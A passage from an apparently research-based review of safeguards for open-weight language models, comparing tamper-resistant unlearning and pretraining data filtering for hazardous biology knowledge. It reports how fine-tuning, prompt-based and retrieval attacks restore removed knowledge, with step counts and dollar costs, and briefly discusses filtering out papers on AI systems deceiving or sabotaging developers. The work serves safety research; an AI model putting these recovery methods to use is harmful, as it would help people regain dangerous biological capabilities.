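The choice of tamper loss also mattered. Maximising the attacker's own loss taught the model to block only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. Maximising entropy, which means training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better, and the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any step.

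Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including some they added because those attacks had broken earlier versions. They reported that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and resisted tampering far better than 12 other safeguards that left models with similar general ability. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, and did not consider attacks that use only prompts.

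### How the methods compare under attack

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared TAR, circuit breaking, RMU and five other methods. They used each to remove biology knowledge from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and then tried eleven ways of getting it back. Their fine-tuning attacks were small, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Before the attacks, they rated each unlearned model as follows:

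unlearning score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing in biology and has lost no general ability. A conversation test counts for half of the general ability measure, and two exams make up the rest. Circuit breaking lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96, the highest of the eight methods. The table gives the results for the best version of each method.

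| Method | Unlearning score | Biology quiz after unlearning | Biology quiz after worst tampering | MMLU | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.95 | 24% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 31% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
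| Representation noising | 0.78 | 29% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

A high unlearning score did not mean that the unlearning would last. Erasure of language memory had the second-highest score, but tampering restored the model's biology accuracy to its original level. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised biology accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

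TAR was the only method that held up, but the model could barely produce fluent text. Its conversation rating fell from 7.8 to 1.2, and its MMLU score fell by ten points. This conflicts with Tamirisa and colleagues' claim that TAR preserves general ability, though they judged this mainly by MMLU, which doesn't test fluency. Che and colleagues included a TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, so a faulty reproduction probably doesn't fully explain the poor result. All the results come from one fairly small model, and others may behave differently.

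TAR's resistance to fine-tuning also had gaps. Deeb and Roger note that the original TAR paper already showed a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common technique that needs little compute because it trains only a small number of additional weights. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study that removed refusals with ten examples, re-examined such defences with colleagues in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that attackers can undo even defences designed to resist tampering, and that the outcome can depend heavily on the attack's settings. A defence that survives 26 attacks may therefore fail against a slightly different one.

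Developers can also use TAR to protect refusals rather than to suppress knowledge. SEAM, a newer defence, protects refusals by training the model so that weight changes that would make it better at harmful answers also make it worse at ordinary tasks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers from models protected by TAR or SEAM using simple methods that involve no further training, with success rates from 16% to 96%. Both defences guard against fine-tuning, which an attacker doesn't need if the model already has the knowledge.

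### What the methods of 2026 can withstand

A March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues reports that the best tamper resistance outside testers have found lasts for several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. It also reports that leading unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

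The developers of these defences often report much better results, with resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Part of the difference comes from counting examples instead of steps. One step usually covers a batch of examples, so 300 steps at 64 examples per step would use 19,200. But Casper and colleagues also think the defences are too narrow, since each trains the model against only a few kinds of tampering. They suggest using a wider range of attacks, training for longer, or starting during pretraining. They accept that training a finished model may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

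Researchers keep publishing new unlearning methods, but the usual tests reveal little about whether the knowledge is gone. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both test on Zephyr-7B, the model Li and colleagues used in 2024, and measure accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. RMU did well on these measures too, but ten harmless examples were enough to undo most of its effect.

Passing a single recovery test is also weak evidence that knowledge is gone. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to restore knowledge by removing a pattern of internal activity. The model treated with NPO regained 64% of its lost accuracy, while one treated with gradient difference showed no confirmed recovery. Yet in tests by Che and colleagues, tampering raised the biology accuracy of a gradient difference model from 25% to 67%. The two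 versions of gradient difference may have differed, but the contrast shows why a method should be tested against several kinds of attack before anyone concludes that it removes knowledge.

Some researchers have tried to replace dangerous knowledge rather than erase it, by training the model on false information about a hazardous procedure so that its answers mislead attackers. Casper and colleagues consider this a possible complement to unlearning, but note that the false information doesn't reliably carry over to new situations and can distort the model's knowledge of related subjects. The technique is also hard to apply at scale.

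Erasing knowledge wouldn't stop a model from using hazardous material that it finds online or receives in a prompt. Circuit breaking can disrupt the model's handling of such material wherever it comes from. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which circuit breaking worked well against this kind of use, but only until someone tampered with the model.

It is also unclear how much several hundred or even several thousand training steps would hinder an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text could be harder than paying for the computation, but they leave open whether this would be a serious obstacle. The RMU experiments suggest that it often wouldn't be, because training on harmless text can bring back hidden knowledge. An attacker would need dangerous text only if the model had lost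 the knowledge.

A more thorough option is distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that remains hidden in the old ones. It could still learn anything the unlearned model reveals in its outputs, so the first round of unlearning would have to be thorough. Training a second model also costs money, which cancels much of the saving that made unlearning attractive. At that price, filtering the pretraining data becomes a serious alternative, because it can be harder to undo than methods applied after pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites up to 10,000 training steps to undo filtering in one language model, compared with a few hundred for the later methods.

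## Does filtering the pretraining data keep dangerous knowledge out?

Unlike unlearning, pretraining data filtering removes dangerous documents or passages before the model can learn from them. Testing it properly is expensive because researchers have to train whole models from scratch, with and without the dangerous text. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives this cost as one reason the method went so long without public study. Companies could afford the tests but had commercial and legal reasons not to describe their training data.

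The paper behind the post, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is a joint project of EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team built a filter for hazardous biology, trained models on the filtered text and then tried to teach them the material it had removed.

### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues aimed to remove the knowledge covered by the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice quiz on dangerous subjects. The quiz's developers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers related to its questions and 66,360 papers on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

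The first stage is a blocklist. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from the hazardous papers and then checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers, which left 6,178 terms. Some are closely tied to dangerous viruses, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others belong to ordinary biology, such as "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. This is a simple text search, so it takes little compute even on 410 million documents. It flagged 8.42% of them.

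In the second stage, a classifier reviews the flagged documents. The team fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, to estimate the probability that a document contains the targeted knowledge. Almost all the labelled examples were scientific papers, while most web text is not, so the team had another model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier splits long documents into parts and removes the whole document if any part scores above 0.0105, a probability of about 1%.

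O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in a main phase, on 500 billion tokens of web text, and a final phase, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and practice exercises. They focused on two versions of the filter. In the main phase, both versions removed every document the blocklist flagged. In the final phase, the "strong" filter did the same, removing 9.36% of documents, while the "weak" filter sent flagged documents to the classifier and removed 4.96%. The weak filter replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same. Even running both the blocklist and the classifier on all the text would have added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

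Most of the text removed in the main phase was probably harmless. In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). Precision seems to be even lower on ordinary web pages. Llama labelled only about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged pages as hazardous, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases. The classifier gives a similar figure. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have removed 0.94% of the main-phase documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels and the team did not measure the error rate on the training text itself.

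Even with the classifier's review, the weak filter wrongly removed documents such as a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. A perfect classifier would still discard some harmless text if it could only keep or remove whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work showing that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

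### What the filtered models knew

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters, the same design and the same amount of training. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once to make up for those removed. Since the data was the only planned difference, comparing these models shows the effect of filtering much more directly than comparing two companies' products could.

The standard WMDP quiz turned out to be a poor test of ignorance. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and three larger models scored above 50% when they saw only the answer options and not the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also ran a second test that hides the options from the model. It takes each of the four possible answers separately and calculates:

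answer score = (sum of ln *p* over the answer's tokens) ÷ length of the answer

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The four options never appear together in the model's input, so it can't compare them for clues. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
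|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better on multiple choice, where the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The remaining lead may come from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. It could also come from surviving knowledge that is enough to recognise a right answer but not to produce one.

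The team checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less familiar with the multiple-choice format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice exercises, after removing any that contained blocked terms. Both models gained about two points on the biology questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and hardly at all with the weak one. The weak filter's higher average is probably not a real benefit of filtering, because it comes mostly from one test, predicting the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after the multiple-choice practice.

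EleutherAI concludes from these results that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems right for the abilities the team tested. But a general exam would hardly detect the loss of specialist knowledge, such as immunology, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. The models were also weak to begin with. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full biology quiz, compared with 72% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text.

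### Teaching the models what they missed

To test tamper resistance, the team fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The papers were close to ideal training material for an attacker, because the quiz's developers had drawn their questions from the same collection. The team attacked each model four times, twice by adjusting all the weights and twice with parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

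The filtered models learned from the papers, but they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of this attack. The test stopped there, after about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so it is unknown how many more steps they would have needed to match the unfiltered model. EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after an attack, and doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good training text.

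For comparison, the team protected unfiltered models with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. They also tried a version that trains the model against simulated interference with its internal activity. Before any tampering, both methods lowered quiz scores about as much as filtering did, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised the circuit-breaking model's scores back to the unfiltered level. The team left out TAR because it is expensive and delicate to use and makes models less fluent.

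Few safeguards had faced such a long attack. The longest earlier attack O'Brien and colleagues found was by Łucki and colleagues, and it ran for 3,000 steps of one example each. Differences in data and settings make exact comparisons difficult, but O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering has a more than tenfold advantage over methods applied after pretraining.

The best evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden comes from training on harmless text, which had been enough to undo RMU. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles for more than 10,000 steps, and the filtered models' biology scores did not improve. Circuit breaking failed quickly under the same training. An attacker therefore needs text on the subject to restore a filtered model's knowledge, and a company that fine-tunes the model for ordinary work won't undo the safeguard by accident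 unless its data includes such text.

Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers. Interfering directly with the filtered models' internal activity also raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when the options were hidden. Models with both defences resisted these two attacks better than models with filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make relearning harder by training the filtered models on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the hazardous papers in two versions, one with subtle errors and one close to nonsense, and added the rewritten papers to the data for the final phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. The team suspects that the fake papers familiarised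 the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

A newer method has had more success in strengthening filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains a model on filtered text but regularly interrupts this with steps that adjust the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Medical knowledge served as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as a model that had only been filtered to match an unfiltered model's predictions. Stronger suppression somewhat reduces performance on other text, though this trade-off became more favourable in larger models. The result doesn't show how the method would work on a narrower subject such as dangerous virology, or in a model many times larger.

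### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The models answered the questions once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

When answering from memory, the filtered models did little better than chance. When given the abstract, they nearly matched the unfiltered model. The questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the experiment shows that filtered models can read and use a relevant passage, but not that they can find the right papers or combine many of them into a working plan.

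With circuit breaking added, the filtered models often failed to give the right answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. The team then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the models on hazardous papers and then giving them the abstracts. None of the defences withstood this, because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking and the abstracts supply the information that filtering removed.

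O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the information with a search tool gains little from the model, since they could read the search results themselves. This argument is more convincing for experts than for novices, who may need the model to explain the results. A filtered model's ability to use information it retrieves is a weakness here, but it could be useful in a hosted service. A company could offer everyone the filtered model and give only approved scientists access to a database of sensitive papers.

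### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting it, from a simple search for the names of dangerous things to a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. They rated five of the six by:

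F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means the detector makes no mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on all the training text would have been too expensive, so the team tried a two-step filter in which the small model flagged documents and Sonnet reviewed them.

The two-step filter failed, as a model trained on the text it let through did slightly better on dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. The detectors had earned their high ratings on documents that a language model wrote for the test, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages are different enough to have misled Sonnet. Filtering with the small model alone worked better, cutting accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% with no significant loss in general knowledge, natural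 science, prose or code. Results in mathematics were noisier across filter settings.

A fall of 2.9 points sounds small next to O'Brien and colleagues' results, but Anthropic's unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The two studies are easier to compare by the share of the lead over guessing that filtering removed:

share removed = (unfiltered accuracy − filtered accuracy) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

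In the Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, filtering removed 33% of the model's score above the 25% expected from guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). On the full biology quiz, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% and their filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%, which are reductions of 46% and 42% by the same measure. The effects are similar in size, even though the subjects and models differed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back, so the evidence for tamper resistance comes from O'Brien and colleagues.

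OpenAI's results are less favourable. The company trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science and programming. *gpt oss* reports that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for weapons-related content. OpenAI also roughly halved the text taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but it was not. They concluded that filtering had not produced "easy wins".

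Outside testing also suggests that gpt-oss contains a great deal of the relevant biology knowledge. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on the WMDP biology questions, about the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (86.4%). No unfiltered copy exists for comparison, so the score may have been higher without the filter. But gpt-oss is still far more knowledgeable than any model O'Brien and colleagues trained, with or without a filter.

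### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is how much text the developers removed. O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8% of all documents, including a lot of ordinary biology. OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its filter. Halving a dataset is also a mild measure, because a fact that appears in twenty papers would still appear in about ten. The comparison with o4-mini mainly tests this halving, and it isn't a controlled experiment because the two models differ in other ways.

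A filter's mistakes may also matter more as the amount of training text grows. Suppose a filter misses 2% of the hazardous text, and such text is equally common in every dataset. In 10 trillion tokens, the filter would miss more than a third as much hazardous text as there was in all of O'Brien and colleagues' 550 billion tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling on this scale as the critical challenge for filtering. Filtering won't necessarily fail in larger models, though. Maiwald and colleagues cite experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced performance on the filtered subject more as the models grew.

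The weaknesses of the quiz explain only part of the difference. A model with no knowledge of the subject that got all 405 guessable questions right would score about 49%, well short of gpt-oss's 86%. But gpt-oss can reason at length before it answers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested their models without this. gpt-oss could sometimes have worked out an answer from general biology that the filter was never meant to remove.

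OpenAI's results are therefore fairly good evidence that light filtering has little effect on a capable model with broad scientific training. They are much weaker evidence about a filter as aggressive as O'Brien and colleagues', which OpenAI did not try. Wallace and colleagues also point out that if halving the biology data made little difference, an attacker may not gain much from simply adding more of it.

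### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering works less well against harms that require no specialist knowledge. Pratyush Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text with toxic and other harmful material removed, then taught the models to refuse. Some attacks worked better on these models than on models that had seen the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues retested two of the models. The filtered one was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was much easier to manipulate when the prompt included sample exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests.

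Maini and colleagues suggested that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as being abusive or trying to comply with any request, but not to precise knowledge. A model can piece together an insult from words and attitudes found throughout its training text, but the details of a laboratory protocol appear in only a small number of documents. If a filter removes those documents, the model can't easily reconstruct the protocol. This explanation fits the results so far, but those results come from different models and filters, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of harm under the same conditions.

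Filtering out deception is probably more like filtering out toxicity than virology. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers, along with text that encourages such behaviour. They hope this would make models less able and less inclined to do these things. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, it is more likely to make them less able than less inclined. A filter might keep a model from learning how a particular monitoring system works, but lying takes no technical knowledge, and people lie in novels, news reports and court records that no developer would want to remove.

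## Does filtering hold up against larger models and determined users?

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from models with 6.9 billion parameters, which O'Brien and colleagues attacked mainly by training them on the filtered-out material. The largest open-weight models are far bigger and might learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses. Instead of retraining the model, a determined user might also have it look up the missing knowledge or work it out.

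### How the effect changes with size

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small know too little about dangerous subjects to give a useful result, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless forget domain. The retain domain included related subjects such as biology.

One study compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes individual tokens. Only about 23% of the documents in the training text contained no medical tokens at all, so medical knowledge can easily get past a document filter. Yet about half the tokens in the documents removed by the document filter were not medical. A token filter can cut a sentence about food poisoning from an article on farming and keep the rest.

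Nobody could label billions of tokens by hand, so Rathi and Radford started from an existing model whose internal activity other researchers had broken down into thousands of recognisable patterns. They picked out 600 patterns related to medicine, labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. Then they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over all the training text. The most effective version of the filter replaced every flagged token with a blank marker.

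They measured the effect as a slowdown in learning:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Both filters had more effect in larger models. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without the medical tokens therefore predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

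Other tests support the text-prediction results, which don't directly measure how useful a model is to someone. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the document-filtered model at least connected it with food.

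Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, trained without text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They suggest that a small model gets better at predicting text on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can do from other text. A larger model, on this explanation, has already learned most of that, so more of its further progress has to come from facts about the subject, which the filter removed.

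It is uncertain how far the trend continues, since the largest Llama 3 model has 81 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples that the filter missed. When they flipped some of their own filter's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made it much less effective. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer can't save much effort by filtering only the later text.

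### Filtering viruses out of protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in tens of millions of known chains. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and someone could misuse them to help design a more dangerous virus.

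The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using a series of filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the sequences. The next removed proteins from viruses that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus (0.3%), and a wider one removed all viral proteins (0.9%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.8%). The team then tested how well the models could predict hidden amino acids, rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.

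On all three tasks, filtering tended to reduce viral performance more in larger models. The mutation task is scored by the correlation between the model's ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the model trained without viral data. On non-viral proteins, the two improved by almost exactly the same amount.

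Filtering affected some viruses much more than others, so the average loss is a poor guide to the effect on any particular virus. In the largest model trained without viruses, about 78% of the damage to amino-acid prediction came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the mutation task, retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss. Their score fell by 0.342, compared with 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Filtering did the most damage where the unfiltered model had performed well.

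### The price of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 435,000 viral sequences, which restored almost all of the lost performance. They estimated the computation as follows:

number of operations = (6*N* + 12*Lsd*) × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is a standard estimate of about six operations per parameter per token. The second covers the operations that compare tokens with one another, which depend on the number of layers *L*, the maximum sequence length *s* and the model width *d*. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

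For the largest model, recovery on amino-acid prediction took at most 24 exaFLOPs. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, can perform 989 × 10¹² operations a second at its peak, and the team assumed that an attacker would achieve 34% of this:

24 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 71,400 seconds ≈ 19.8 hours

At $4 an hour, that costs about $79. The table gives the cost for three sizes. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. The amounts of training data come from running the formula backwards.

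| Parameters | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Training data (billion tokens) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.3–0.4 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.9–1.0 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.8–1.3 | $47–79 |

The total computation required rises with model size, but the amount of data required doesn't clearly rise between the two larger models. Most of the increase in computation between those two comes from the larger one using about four times as much per token.

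These results seem to contradict Rathi and Radford on one point. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation. The teams' different training budgets could explain this. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the share could fall even if the amount needed for recovery rose. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, so any rise in the amount also raised the share. Developers usually give larger models more data, so as models grow, recovery may cost more in dollars but remain very cheap compared with pretraining.

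Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models would cost about $50. One fine-tuning run on 305 million tokens would take close to ten hours on a single H200, a newer Nvidia processor, at $5 an hour. The first term of the formula gives a similar answer, about 13 exaFLOPs (6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million). But the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after this training, so $50 does not cover a full recovery. The same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost roughly $5,000.

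Filtering whole documents may also have less of an advantage over unlearning than O'Brien and colleagues' estimate of more than tenfold suggests. In Rathi and Radford's tests at 1.8 billion parameters, a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to recover as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, while a token-filtered model needed 13 times as much. The comparison with O'Brien and colleagues isn't exact, because medicine is a much broader subject than dangerous virology, and they used quiz scores to compare filtering with a different method, circuit breaking. Still, the benefit of filtering whole documents seems to depend a lot on the subject and the test.

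### Whom the barriers stop

At these prices, the cost of computation would stop hardly anyone. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the resources to run thousands. They expected the training text to be harder to obtain. Their simulated attacker started with papers that the WMDP team had already collected, and they suggest that assembling a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Nobody has measured how good the text has to be for the attack to work.

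How much protection this gives depends on the subject. Public databases already contain most of the relevant protein sequences, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. For laboratory methods, a trained virologist would know which papers to collect but would probably gain least from the model. A novice has more to gain but may lack the skill to tell a sound protocol from a bad one or to fine-tune a model. A well-funded group could hire people to select the protocols and fine-tune the model.

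If a competent person restores the missing knowledge and uploads the result, a novice can download it as easily as an uncensored model. Filtering therefore protects best against people working alone, and only until someone shares a restored copy.

### Looking the knowledge up

A user who supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt doesn't need to change the weights at all. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, express this as:

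*M*′(prompt + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

With the right text in the prompt, a model trained on filtered data answers questions about the forbidden subject much as an unfiltered model would. A better filter wouldn't prevent this, because even a perfect one controls only what is in the weights.

Shumailov and colleagues did not run an experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues' test with paper abstracts in the prompt supports their argument. A real project would require finding and combining many sources, which is harder, but AI agents with search tools are increasingly able to do it.

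An Anthropic researcher has argued that filtering will become more brittle for this reason, and reported that the company had tried it but had not gotten enough assurance against misuse. A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that this was hard to judge without knowing how rigorously Anthropic had filtered and how much dangerous capabilities had fallen.

The one remaining advantage Rathi and Radford see is that a model forced to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject produces more text for a separate safety filter to catch. This helps only where a company hosts the model and runs the filter.

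### Working it out from general science

A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from what remains. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost the concept of a tiger. It still has the concepts of cats, large animals and stripes, because other concepts, such as zebras, depend on them. If a user describes a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Similarly, a developer may want a model to answer school chemistry questions but not to design a bomb, even though both tasks draw on some of the same facts.

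There is much less evidence that models can derive filtered knowledge than that they can look it up. *Nothing from Something* (2026) studies whether small language models can generalise to the number zero when it is new to them. Pretraining on ordinary language helped them learn it faster, but this task is much simpler than deriving a laboratory procedure. The models used GPT-2's 2019 design, and the paper leaves open whether the step-by-step reasoning of newer models would help.

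*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) approaches the problem through probability. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which uses facts that occur only once in a sample to judge how much the sample has missed:

probability that the next fact is new ≈ number of facts seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

A discovery must come from this unseen part. The paper describes a small frontier of plausible conjectures with far more falsehoods beyond it, and even the frontier contains both discoveries and errors. A model that guesses a missing step in a procedure will therefore often guess wrong. Someone has to find out which guesses are right, and in biology this usually takes an experiment.

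Models trained only on old text could provide a cleaner test, because later discoveries should not be in their training data. *Time Machine Experiments* lists four such projects, including talkie and TypewriterLM. But these models are small, so a failure to rediscover something would be weak evidence about the best current models.

The protein study offers some indirect evidence. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families, and data on the others didn't make up for it. On one task, however, fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised the largest filtered model's score for viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Data that passes the filter can therefore restore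 part of a missing ability, at least when the underlying biology is similar.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a skill that no document describes, because it rewards successful attempts regardless of method. GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking during post-training, but its base model already knew about the subject, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can replace knowledge that a filter removed. The main filtering experiments don't settle the question either, because their attackers used text or protein data, not reinforcement learning.

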